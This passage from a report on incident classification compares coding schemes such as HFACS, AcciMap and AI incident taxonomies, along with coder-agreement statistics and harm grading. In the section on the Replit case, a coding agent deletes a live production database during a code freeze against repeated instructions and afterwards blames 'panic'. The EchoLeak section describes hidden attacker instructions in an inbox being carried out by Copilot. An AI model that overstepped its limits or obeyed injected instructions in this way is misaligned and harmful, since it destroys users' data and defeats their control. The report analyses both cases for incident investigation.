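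This takes more time, and coders have to agree about the arrows as well as the boxes. AcciMap also can't make up for missing evidence. If nobody interviewed the hospital's managers, the top half of the map stays empty, much like the top half of HFACS. For an AI database, a reasonable compromise would be a list of coded factors with one extra field, "contributed to", in which the coder can point to another factor in the same record.

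Hindsight is a problem for both methods. Shappell and Wiegmann describe a pilot who is flying home after a long week away and meets a line of thunderstorms. The pilot can go around it, land somewhere else or fly through. If the pilot flies through and arrives safely, probably nobody reports anything. If the plane crashes, coders classify the same choice as a decision error and may also assign a code to the supervisor who approved the flight. Terms such as "poor decision" and "inadequate supervision" can lead coders to judge the choice by its result.

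Requiring an evidence statement to describe what the person knew at the time helps a little. Coding near misses also helps, because it shows how often people make the same choices without causing harm. The Defense Department wants investigators to analyse near misses as rigorously as severe accidents. A database could go further by hiding the outcome from coders until they have recorded the causes. This is easy if they work from a written summary, but not if they work from a newspaper article whose headline reports the damage.

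### Known and potential causes in AI incidents

Editors of AI incident databases seldom have an investigator's report, so the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy includes guesses that are labelled as such. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, describe how coders work from the easiest question to the hardest. In their example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal, translation, is obvious from the news story, so the coder starts there and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". The coder then uses those incidents, the story and expert knowledge to infer the method (a neural network) and then the likely technical causes ("distributional bias" and "limited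 training data").

The coder links each label to a passage in the reports, explains the choice in a comment, and marks the label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is more likely than average. In a first batch of 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were "potential". That figure includes labels for goals, which coders nearly always know. Assuming every goal was "known", about 61 per cent of the labels for methods and causes were "potential".

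The two labels are a very good idea and add almost no work for the coder. Using earlier incidents is riskier. If a coder guesses that a translation error came from limited training data, the next coder to look up translation errors will find that guess and may repeat it. After a few rounds, a count of causes could show a strong pattern that began as one coder's guess. Showing coders only the causes labeled "known" in earlier incidents would reduce this risk.

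MIT's causal taxonomy avoids most of the guessing by asking for much less. It has three fields:

- *Entity* is whether a human, an AI system or something else caused the event.
- *Intent* is whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- *Timing* is whether the event happened before or after deployment.

Each field also has an option for ambiguous or unspecified cases. MIT's incident tracker applies the taxonomy to records from the AIID, and a reader of news stories can often answer all three questions. But the codes show only roughly who or what caused an incident and when, and very little about why it happened. For example, "AI, unintentional, after deployment" describes the Facebook translation and would also describe many self-driving car crashes.

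Even the first field can be contentious. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a similar field, which separates events where the agent acted from those where, for example, a person acted on its output. They marked the answer as debatable in 113 of 487 records.

### Causes of agent incidents and the logs they require

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites HFACS as a model and proposes three types of factor for agents. *System factors* come from how developers trained and built the agent. *Contextual factors* come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered in use. *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Ezell and colleagues stress that this term does not imply a human-like mind. They also list the records an investigator would need for each type.

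| Type of factor | Examples | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Poisoned training data, a vague system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), faulty scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual | Conflicting instructions, more tool access than the task needs, malicious text on a web page | User prompts, the outside information the agent received, each tool's version, permissions and errors |
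| Cognitive | Missing a relevant input, misreading a request, choosing the wrong goal, carrying out an action incorrectly | The model's reasoning traces, responses and actions |

Reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model produces before it answers or acts, are useful for all three types. But the traces are seriously limited, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, because the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

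Many of the records in the table may be kept only briefly. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If a customer with such an agreement discovers an incident, the cognitive error may be impossible to establish.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, the email flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, to show how to code a case with these gaps. They record Copilot's access to an inbox containing an attacker's instructions as a contextual factor. They also conclude that the scaffolding failed to filter the malicious input, but add that its design is not public. For the cognitive error, they say Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Recording both possibilities is more useful than picking one,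 because they would probably need different fixes.

The categories can overlap. An agent's reward function, which scores its behaviour in training, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category best points to a remedy. That works well for a single investigation but makes statistics unreliable, since two analysts with different remedies in mind would code the same fault differently. A usage note like those the CAST/ICAO team writes would prevent most of this inconsistency.

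### Coding the database deletion at Replit

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit deleted a live production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Kumar and colleagues report that the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes. Jason Lemkin, the customer, posted screenshots of messages in which the agent attributed the deletion to panic. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the data loss and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases.

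The table codes the incident under HFACS, MIT's taxonomy and the framework of Ezell and colleagues. The last column uses the "known" and "potential" labels from Pittaras and McGregor. The codes are illustrative, not official findings.

| Scheme and level | Possible code | What the public evidence supports | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFACS: unsafe acts | Violation, or a skill-based error | The agent acted against instructions, but not necessarily in wilful disregard of them | Unsafe act known, category potential |
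| HFACS: preconditions | Technological environment | An agent doing development work could change the live database | Known |
| HFACS: supervision | Inadequate supervision | It is unclear whether the supervisor was the customer or Replit | No basis for a code |
| HFACS: organisational influences | Operational process | Replit introduced the separation only afterwards, and its earlier reasons are not public | Potential |
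| MIT: entity | AI | The agent carried out the deletion | Known |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional | Nothing suggests that losing the data was the goal | Potential |
| MIT: timing | After deployment | A customer was using the product | Known |
| Ezell: system | Scaffolding without an effective block | The deletion went through, but the existing checks are not public | Potential |
| Ezell: contextual | Excessive tool access | The agent had write access to live data during a freeze | Known |
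| Ezell: cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making or action | Only the agent's later messages bear on this | Potential, type unknown |

Under HFACS, a coder should not choose "adverse mental state" based on the agent's messages about panic. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for nearly anything after the event, so these messages are weaker evidence than a reasoning trace from before the deletion, though that trace might also be misleading.

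Shappell and Wiegmann reserve "violation" for wilful disregard of the rules, so the label doesn't necessarily fit here, even though the agent had clear instructions and did the opposite. The instructions might have dropped out of the text the model was processing, which would be an error of observation. The agent might have treated the freeze as covering the code and not the data, an error of understanding. Or it might have put another goal first, an error of decision-making. The full logs could help an investigator choose between these explanations, and each would give the model's developers a different problem to work on.

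Replit could prevent this kind of deletion without knowing which error the agent made, by keeping development agents away from live databases. Excessive access is also the cause with the best public evidence. An agent's level of access would be a natural required field in incident reports, although Kumar and colleagues left tool privileges out of their main analysis because too few of their sources covered them.

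Neither AI scheme in the table has a category for why Replit offered customers an agent with that much access. The reason could have been commercial pressure, a missing review or an oversight by one engineer. HFACS has categories for all three in its upper levels, and an AI schema that collects root causes from developers should have them too.

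## Testing whether coders agree

The codes for the Replit deletion were one reading of the public evidence, and a second coder might have filled in the same table differently. An agreement test measures how often coders differ. Such tests take little effort to run, but the results depend heavily on which statistic the researchers choose and whether the coders had to find the factors themselves.

### Four measures and one small example

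Suppose two coders read the same 100 incident reports and decide whether each one involved a device problem. They agree that 5 did and 85 did not. They disagree about the other 10, with each coder saying yes to 5 that the other rejects.

*Percent agreement* is the share of reports on which the two coders give the same answer, here 90 per cent. The figure is high because device problems are rare in these reports, so coders who nearly always answer no will agree on most of them. Among the 15 reports where at least one coder saw a device problem, they agreed on only 5.

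*Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The observed agreement, $P_o$, is 0.90. Each coder says yes to 10 reports in 100. If they chose those reports at random, both would say yes to 1 per cent of all reports (0.1 × 0.1) and no to 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), so the chance agreement, $P_e$, is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Cohen's kappa is for two coders, and Fleiss' kappa is for more than two.

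*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, $D_o$, is 0.10. The expected disagreement, $D_e$, is the probability that two answers drawn from the pool of all 200 (20 yeses and 180 noes) will differ, which is 0.18. Alpha is therefore 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it also works with any number of coders, missing answers, and ordered scales such as grades of harm.

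The last measure, $r_{wg}$, suits a test in which many people code the same event. It compares the spread of their answers on one code with the spread that random answers would have:

$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{S^2}{\sigma^2_{EU}}, \qquad \sigma^2_{EU} = \frac{A^2 - 1}{12}$$

Here $S^2$ is the variance of the coders' answers and $A$ is the number of possible answers. For a yes/no code, $A$ is 2 and the random variance is 0.25. If a share $p$ of the coders choose the code, $S^2$ is about $p(1-p)$, which gives:

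$$r_{wg} \approx 1 - 4p(1-p)$$

A code chosen by 5 per cent of coders scores 0.81, one chosen by 71 per cent scores 0.18, and one chosen by half scores 0.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good score. On a widely used scale for kappa, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. Krippendorff requires at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and allows only tentative ones between 0.667 and 0.80. A score of 0.67 is therefore substantial by the first standard but barely usable by the second.

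### Why a good average can hide bad codes

A high mean $r_{wg}$ can hide poor agreement on the codes that most coders think explain the accident. If a list has 147 yes/no codes, and 5 per cent of coders choose each of 140 codes while 71 per cent choose each of the other seven, the mean is 0.78, but each of those seven scores only 0.18. Adding codes that plainly don't apply, such as one for altitude sickness on a hospital ward, would raise the mean further.

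Percent agreement can mislead in the same way even for a single category. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, had three reviewers mark which kinds of safety concept appeared in American accident narratives, and compared their answers for 232 of them. The reviewers were unanimous about contributing factors in 94.8 per cent of the narratives, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.06. In all of these 220 narratives, they had marked contributing factors as absent. They disagreed about the other 12, so there was no narrative in which all three saw a contributing factor.

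Kappa is the better guide there, but with only 12 disputed narratives, a few different answers would have changed it a lot. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) notes a similar problem with alpha, which one changed label can shift dramatically in a test with 100 texts. The safest practice is to publish the result for each code along with the number of coders who chose it, so readers can see what the average contains.

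### 123 naval aviators and 147 codes

O'Connor ran the first published test of the Defense Department's version of HFACS, which has 147 nanocodes. The coders were 123 Navy and Marine Corps aviators on a course for aviation safety officers, who help investigate accidents in their squadrons. They had 25 hours of training in human factors and aerospace medicine, but only two hours of practice with the scheme. For a graded assignment, each aviator read an account of one real mishap and marked the codes they thought applied.

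| | Aeroplane mishap | Helicopter mishap |
|---|---|---|
| Aviators | 58 | 65 |
| Codes that at least half of them chose | 7 | 10 |
| Range of $r_{wg}$ for those codes | 0 to 0.29 | 0.07 to 0.56 |
| Share of the remaining codes with $r_{wg}$ of at least 0.6 | 72% | 88% |
| Codes that two experts chose | 21 | 26 |
| Expert codes that aviators matched more often than chance | 6 | 9 |
| Expert codes that aviators matched less often than chance | 8 | 9 |

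The aviators agreed quite well about what had not caused the mishaps but poorly about what had. In a typical case, about 71 per cent of them chose "checklist error" for the aeroplane mishap, and the code scored 0.16 for agreement. O'Connor counted 0.6 as substantial agreement, and none of the 17 popular codes reached it. (His figures are slightly lower than the shortcut formula gives, apparently because he used the sample variance.)

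This is a strict test, because a code scores at least 0.6 only if about 89 per cent or more of the coders choose it, or about 11 per cent or fewer do. In the helicopter mishap, 88 per cent chose the code for inadequate oversight by commanders, which was just too few, though most safety managers would be content with a majority that large. Most of the other popular codes were chosen by much smaller majorities, so the general finding doesn't depend on where he set the threshold.

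The aviators may have agreed with the experts even less than the table shows. In the aeroplane mishap, they matched the experts better than chance on six codes, including those for misjudged priorities and for risk assessment of programmes. The comparison gives agreement on these two as 74 and 90 per cent, but neither is in O'Connor's own list of the codes that at least half of the aviators chose. If that list is right, the aviators matched the experts better than chance on only four of 21 codes. The experts also thought rule-breaking had been routine in the aeroplane case, but only 14 per cent of the aviators agreed.

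O'Connor blamed overlapping definitions for much of the disagreement. The scheme defines "complacency" partly as an attitude of overconfidence, but "overconfidence" is also a code. He thought at least a third of the codes could be cut. More training would help too, though he suspected that no amount would be enough with so many similar codes.

He judged the scheme by three standard criteria for taxonomies, which come from earlier work by the psychologist Edwin Fleishman and colleagues:

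- *Internal validity* is whether the taxonomy is logically organised and no longer than it needs to be. Novices should be able to use it reliably after little training, so researchers test it by measuring agreement between coders.
- *External validity* is whether the taxonomy achieves what its designers wanted. Here that meant identifying the causes of mishaps accurately, and the comparison with the experts was the test.
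- *Usefulness* is whether the taxonomy is efficient and helps the people who need it, for example by letting them follow trends in causes.

The second test is limited because the two experts settled on their codes by consensus and could have been wrong about the accident. Matching their codes is useful evidence that a coder reads the account as an expert would, but only a better investigation could show whether the experts' reading was correct.

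*Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010) later tested the scheme with better-prepared coders. In the study, 22 trained military officers coded an interview with someone involved in a dangerous aviation incident. The mean kappa was 0.75, which most researchers would accept. But on average, only 22.5 per cent of the codes selected as causes were chosen by at least half the officers. An official deciding whether to adopt the scheme could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure they saw.

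### The dispute over HFACS

Much of the argument over HFACS's reliability is about averages like that one. *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers published between 2001 and 2014 and concluded that most of them reported acceptable agreement. Agreement was higher with more training, larger samples and schemes that stayed close to the original. Wiegmann and Shappell created HFACS, so they were assessing tests of their own work.

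Burnham (2017), who worked at the US Air Force's safety centre, disputed the review in a letter to the same journal. By his count, only six of the 14 papers specifically examined agreement between coders, and five of those six found HFACS unreliable. The sixth had just two coders. Three of the five were studies by O'Connor and colleagues, which the review had listed as reliable based on their overall figures. Burnham pointed out that O'Connor and colleagues had themselves attributed the good overall figures to coders rejecting codes that clearly didn't apply. These three were also the only studies in the review with more than ten coders.

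He added that the Air Force stopped coding class C and D ground mishaps, the two lowest classes he mentions, on 1 October 2015 because the Defense Department's version was unreliable.

Shappell argued in a reply printed with the letter that nanocodes are local additions that each organisation writes for itself, not part of HFACS. He said the review had tried to judge the four levels and 19 categories separately from them. He thought it unwise to drop the whole framework when the Air Force could have shortened the list of nanocodes. He also attributed some of the poor results to flaws in the studies, such as untrained coders, too few accidents, and asking coders to identify causal factors before classifying them.

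Shappell is right that a test of 147 nanocodes can't show that 19 categories are unreliable. But he didn't answer Burnham's point that two of the three studies that tested the original scheme had found it unreliable. It is also odd to call a study flawed for having coders identify factors, since investigators have to do that in every real case.

### Sorting 95 ready-made factors

*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) reports a much larger test of the original 19 categories. The 125 coders were safety professionals who had just finished a two-day HFACS course. Each sorted the same 95 causal factors, five per category, taken from real accident reports. The research team, which included Shappell and Wiegmann, concluded that the results supported the scheme's reliability.

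Ergai's dissertation, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2013), gives the detailed figures. Fifty-nine of the coders repeated the exercise two weeks later, so Ergai could also measure how consistent each coder was over time.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Different coders | Same coder, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among the four levels | 0.79 | 0.87 |
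| Choosing among the 19 categories | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Coders were fairly good at telling an unsafe act from an organisational problem but less good at choosing the exact category. When they coded the same factors a second time, they chose the same category for only 78 per cent of them on average, so some of the disagreement came from individual coders being inconsistent.

The average for the 19 categories again conceals a wide range. Alpha was 0.82 for both "physical environment" and "failure to correct a known problem", but five categories scored below 0.6:

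| Category | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Skill-based error | 0.56 |
| Supervisory violation | 0.53 |
| Inadequate supervision | 0.51 |
| Planned inappropriate operations | 0.49 |
| Decision error | 0.46 |

Skill-based errors and decision errors were the two most common unsafe acts in the studies of American airline accidents, so some of the best-known HFACS statistics depend on a distinction that trained coders find difficult. Three of the four supervision categories are also on this list, so counts of how often supervisors failed to supervise, planned badly or broke the rules may be unreliable.

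These results probably overstate how well coders would agree on real accident reports, which contain many sentences that nobody has edited for clarity. Ergai first tried the statements on ten graduate students and rewrote those that many of them got wrong or found ambiguous. Even so, the 125 professionals spread one of the final statements across 11 of the 19 categories, and the most popular category got only 22 per cent of the answers.

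### What reconciles the results

*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011, *Safety Science*) found low consensus among air traffic staff. Ergai suggests that such results can differ from her own partly because her coders only had to classify the factors, while coders in many reliability studies, including an earlier one by Olsen and Shorrock, received whole incident reports and had to find the factors themselves.

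The number of codes also affects agreement. A test of AcciMap shows this more clearly because its coders also received a ready-made list of factors. Goode and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*, asked people who run outdoor activities to classify factors from incident reports. The scheme divided 14 broad codes into 107 fine ones. Coders' agreement was close to acceptable for the broad codes and poor for the fine ones. The coders and the factors were the same at both levels, so neither can explain the difference.

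The studies' findings therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. People with a couple of days' training can sort clearly worded factors into a few broad groups quite consistently. They are less consistent with 19 categories, much less consistent with more than a hundred, and also less consistent when they have to find the factors first. Training helps, but the 22 trained officers in the study by O'Connor and colleagues still mostly disagreed about which codes were causes.

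It is harder to say how much each of these matters, because O'Connor's aviators differed from Ergai's professionals in their training, their list of codes and their task. None of these studies ran a fairer experiment, in which two groups would get the same reports, one group would find the factors and the other would be given them, and both would be scored on the broad and the fine codes.

This is another reason for an AI incident database to use broad codes for every record, and detailed cause codes only where its own coders have shown they can agree on them. The test of agreement should use the material those coders will work from, such as news stories.

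### Who does the coding

A reporter such as the nurse with the infusion pump knows the most about the event but usually has the least practice in coding. O'Connor recommends testing a scheme on many of its likely users, since most studies had compared pairs of specially trained coders. He notes that the earlier HFACS studies with good agreement gave their coders 10 to 16 hours of training, which no hospital will give every nurse who might file a report. Without training, agreement may be inconsistent. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three people labelled texts from several social science studies without practice or discussion, and their agreement varied a great deal from one study to the next, sometimes falling below the usual thresholds.

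Trained analysts can do far better with a short list and written rules. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures in services that run AI models for customers into four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Two of them first coded about a fifth of the incidents separately, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. Five engineers then labelled the incidents. When the team relabelled 31 of them as a check, kappa was 0.89, although with so few incidents the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.75. Practice and discussion beforehand probably explain part of the agreement, as with the pair who classified patient safety investigations with the ICPS.

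Language models can code thousands of records cheaply, so databases are increasingly likely to rely on them. The results so far vary widely.

In aviation, the hard part is again getting every cause right. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) reports that a model tuned for HFACS matched the reference codes exactly in 18 per cent of cases and at least partly in 88 per cent. Someone counting causes needs the lower, exact-match figure.

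Nanyonga and colleagues asked models to extract safety concepts from 300 American accident narratives and to link causes to effects. They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 per cent that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. SmolLM2, a very small model, scored at most 32 per cent for concepts and 7 per cent for links. Qwen3-8B, which is larger but still small, scored 51 per cent for concepts and 35 per cent for links on a subset of 35 narratives. These scores are a poor guide to the best models of 2026, but here too the links, which are what an AcciMap adds to a list of codes, were harder to get right than the codes.

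The same study shows why database operators should check the evidence a model cites. SmolLM2 had to support its answers with quotations, but even with its best set of instructions, only 59 per cent of the quotations appeared word for word in the narrative. A text search can find the ones that don't match, but a person still has to read some of the others to check that they support the code.

Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four models the background and overview of 19 radiotherapy incidents and asked for root causes, lessons and suggested actions. They judged the answers partly by similarity in meaning to reference text and partly by expert review. This is a reasonable first test of whether the suggestions are sensible, but it doesn't measure agreement between independent coders, because an expert may accept a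 plausible root cause without having thought of it alone. *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports* is better designed to measure agreement, because clinicians reviewed 146 coroners' reports without seeing the model's answers before the researchers calculated kappa.

### When a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, by then an old and fairly small model, on AI incident records. The model decided whether each record matched a precise question, such as whether a self-driving vehicle had caused injury or damage. Three people rated a sample for that question, and four rated a sample for a question about chatbots and self-harm.

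| Mean kappa | Between people | Between the model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Self-driving vehicles: the harmful event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots and self-harm: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Chatbots and self-harm: who was at risk | 0.51 | 0.41 |

A full match requires both the right kind of subject and the right kind of event. On that combined decision, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, but it did worse on one component of each question, which the overall score would not have shown. Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check because it covers a single run of one model and very few pairs of raters. They also suspect that one rater may have seen the model's labels, because that rater and the model agreed perfectly.

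*Unmitigated?* (2026) reports a similar result for company documents. GPT-5.2 classified passages by whether they acknowledged any AI risk. Kappa between the model and the human coders ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between the human coders.

A model doesn't need superhuman judgement to agree with people better than they agree with each other. Suppose each person gives the most common answer to a yes/no question 80 per cent of the time and slips at random otherwise. Two people will then agree on 68 per cent of the records, while a model that always gives the common answer will agree with each of them on 80 per cent. The result shows that the model codes consistently, but it will also be consistently wrong where the common answer is wrong, as with the faulty keypad on the morphine pump.

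A model's errors can also be concentrated in one category. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three large models vote on how to sort 6,639 incidents, nearly all of them software security flaws, into 20 categories based on a well-known list of security risks. They then checked the labels against human judgements. The labels were right 93 per cent of the time for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model, but only 13 per cent of the time for weaknesses in vector databases, which store text as numbers so that a model can search it.

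Counting the labels in that second category would give more than seven times the number of genuine cases the models had found. Lambros and Wilson found that accuracy depended on how clearly a category's definition separated it from similar categories. For example, the models often confused the exposure of a system's hidden instructions with prompt injection, because many attackers do both. Human coders would also struggle to tell these apart, and letting coders assign both categories might help more than a better model.

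Lambros and Wilson's method of checking is worth copying because it keeps the reviewer's first judgement independent. A reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents from the text alone, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision. Lambros and Wilson then used the measured error rates to correct the count for each category. However, all 323 of their separate spot checks of the labels' accuracy used security advisories, and none used the 342 incidents from a database of news stories. Their corrections are therefore much weaker for news stories, which most AI incident databases rely on.

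### Agreement tests on AI incident taxonomies

Few AI incident collections have published a sample that two people coded independently. The largest such test discussed here is in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gathered 1,331 child-related incidents from the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and the AIID. Two team members coded the incidents, and the team measured agreement on a random 150 before the two settled their differences.

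| What they coded | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Category of harm | Alpha | 0.73 |
| Main failure behind the harm | Alpha | 0.67 |
| Whether to flag a plausible worst case | Kappa | 0.58 |

The coders agreed slightly less about what went wrong than about the harm, as one would expect when the evidence is mostly public reporting. They had most trouble telling improper use from malicious use, and a breach of the norms of a setting from a failure to follow rules. Each incident could have only one main failure, which probably made this worse, because two coders who saw the same two failures could still record different ones. Jiao and colleagues treat everything that depends on the failure codes as provisional. Other databases should likewise publish their agreement figures with a similar warning.

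*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports an earlier, much smaller test, in which three of the people who wrote a taxonomy of AI security incidents used it to code five incidents. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes that coders share by the number that any of them used. (In the example of the device problem, the same calculation gives 5 out of 15, or 0.33.) The mean was 0.71, and ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was about 0.55. The biggest disagreements were about harm, which two of the three coders knew less about. Five incidents are too few to show much, particularly when the coders wrote the categories.

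The AIID's own taxonomies have a longer record of use. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with codes from CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 with codes from Goals, Methods and Failures. Those counts don't show whether a second person would choose the same codes. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that examines this for MIT's tracker by comparing eight models with two expert reviewers who worked independently.

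Kumar and colleagues declined to give an agreement figure for the Agent Incident Registry. One curator made or settled the original labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check was not an independent test. Because people tend to accept a reasonable label they have already seen, a kappa would probably have been high and meaningless. The check was still useful for finding mistakes, and Kumar and colleagues were right to report it only as a review.

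They also tested how much the 113 records with a debatable answer about the agent's role could change their results. Any database can run this test without a second coder. Among the 380 records in which they thought the agent had acted, 33 per cent involved realised harm. Leaving out the debatable records gave 32 per cent. When they reassigned those records in whichever way would move the result furthest, the share ranged from 27 to 42 per cent.

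## Grading severity

Kumar and colleagues needed only a yes or no for each record to count realised harm in the Agent Incident Registry. On this two-grade severity scale, a lost afternoon's work and a death get the same grade. Hospitals and regulators usually want more grades so that they can look at the worst incidents first, but each extra grade adds a boundary that coders can disagree about.

### The NCC MERP index as a decision tree

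NCC MERP publishes its index of medication errors with a flowchart of yes/no questions, which leads the coder to one of the nine categories:

1. Did an actual error occur? If not, the category is A.
2. Did the error reach the patient? If not, it is B.
3. Did the error contribute to or result in the patient's death? If so, it is I.
4. Did the patient come to harm? If not, it is D if the patient needed extra monitoring or treatment to prevent harm, and C otherwise.
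5. Did the patient need an intervention to sustain life, such as resuscitation or intubation? If so, it is H.
6. Was the harm permanent? If so, it is G.
7. Did the error put the patient in hospital or prolong a stay? If so, it is F, and if not, E.

The morphine overdose was an actual error that reached the patient, who survived. NCC MERP (2022) defines harm as pain or any impairment of the body's physical, emotional or psychological function or structure, so being barely rousable counts as harm. The harm had passed by evening. The antidote was probably not an intervention to sustain life, because the patient did not need help with breathing. The category is therefore E if the patient went home on the planned day, or F if the doctors kept the patient another night.

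Suppose a nurse forgets to give a patient the evening dose of a blood thinner. A colleague notices the next morning, and an extra blood test shows no problem. The index counts an omission as reaching the patient, so a coder who chose B because no drug was given would be wrong. The correct category is D, because the patient came to no harm but needed the test. If the doctor had thought a test unnecessary, the same mistake would have been a C, so the category depends partly on how cautious the staff were.

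The letters are also not a strict ranking of harm. An incident that puts a patient on a ventilator for an hour before a complete recovery is graded H, while one that causes permanent hearing loss is graded G.

An earlier revision, described in NCC MERP's 25-year report, widened the harmful categories to include errors that "may have contributed to" harm. A count of category I therefore includes deaths that the error may not have caused. The 2022 revision was much smaller. According to NCC MERP's announcement, it changed the colours on the index's circular chart, where category A had been red and death green, so that death is now red.

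### Fewer grades, better agreement

*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) reports a test of the index with users of MEDMARX, a database of medication errors. Of the 550 people contacted, 119 agreed to take part and 101 finished. Each was randomly assigned to categorise 27 written scenarios with the index alone, a paper flowchart or a computer version of the flowchart. Kappa was 0.61 overall, and neither flowchart improved it. When the researchers merged the nine categories into six, kappa rose to 0.74.

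The flowcharts probably didn't help because they ordered the questions without making them easier to answer. Someone who can't decide whether drowsiness counts as harm will have the same trouble with a flowchart on paper or on a screen. Merging categories plausibly improved agreement, since coders who had chosen neighbouring categories now agreed, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals ran from 0.41 to 0.81 for nine categories and from 0.56 to 0.90 for six.

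The Harm Scale in the American Common Formats has fewer grades, but coders still disagree about the middle ones. In *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, nine doctors, nurses and pharmacists, all trained on the scale, rated the same 400 cases, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.51. They agreed most about death and least about mild harm, and more experienced raters were not consistently more reliable.

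*The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports inter-rater agreement from two surveys of hospital managers, with a kappa of 0.51 for the older version of the scale and 0.47 for the newer one. Managers using the older version struggled to tell "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm". The newer version removed that problem but left managers unsure where moderate harm began and ended.

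This matters because most incidents are at the mild end. Of the incidents that NHS England received with a harm grade between July and September 2025, 94 per cent were graded no harm or low harm, the two lowest grades. If English staff have the same difficulty as the American raters, the least reliable boundaries affect the most incidents.

Using more raters helps. The nine clinicians' results implied a reliability of 0.85 if more than two people rated each case. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases, so it can be high even when raters often miss each other by one grade. The standard formula for averaging $k$ raters is:

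$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

If three raters reach a reliability of 0.85, a single rater would reach about 0.65 and two would reach about 0.79. Walsh, Harik and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Harm in Health Care*, studied ratings of the same eight types of event and estimated that a single rater would put about 5 per cent of reviews for severe harm in the wrong category. Adding a second rater made the ratings much more reliable. Health services will not have three people grade every fall, but they could ask for a second opinion on cases near an important boundary between categories.

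Merging grades also loses information. If an analyst combined E and F, the totals would no longer show how many errors kept patients in hospital. A database could avoid this by storing the answer to every yes/no question in the flowchart, including the one that separates C from D, and having software derive the category. Analysts could then merge categories whenever they needed reliable totals, and a reviewer could see which question two coders had answered differently.

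### Grading only the harm that happened

Coders may also disagree because some grade the harm an incident caused and others grade the harm it could have caused. This likely explains why, in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, 110 nurses graded a mislabelled specimen as moderate harm while 103 called it a "sentinel event", a term for the most serious incidents.

NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* requires staff to grade the actual effect on the patient, using the best information available, and not to speculate about more severe potential harm. NHS England wants grades that describe the event accurately and allow comparisons within an organisation. The grade also has legal consequences, because moderate or worse harm triggers the duty of candour, which requires the hospital to be open with the patient. If staff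 graded potential harm, a wrong drug that a nurse caught in time could count as fatal.

Staff still have to make some predictions. Physical harm is graded severe if it is likely to limit the patient's independence for six months or more, and nobody can know on the day of a fall how long the limits will last. Staff can change the grade later and should explain the change in the free text.

NHS England allows speculation in a separate field. When an incident involved no patients, such as a failed oxygen supply in an empty bay, NHS England asks reporters whether it creates an imminent risk of severe harm or death. National reviewers treat the answers as subjective and use them to decide which reports to read first.

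### How European aviation scores what could have happened

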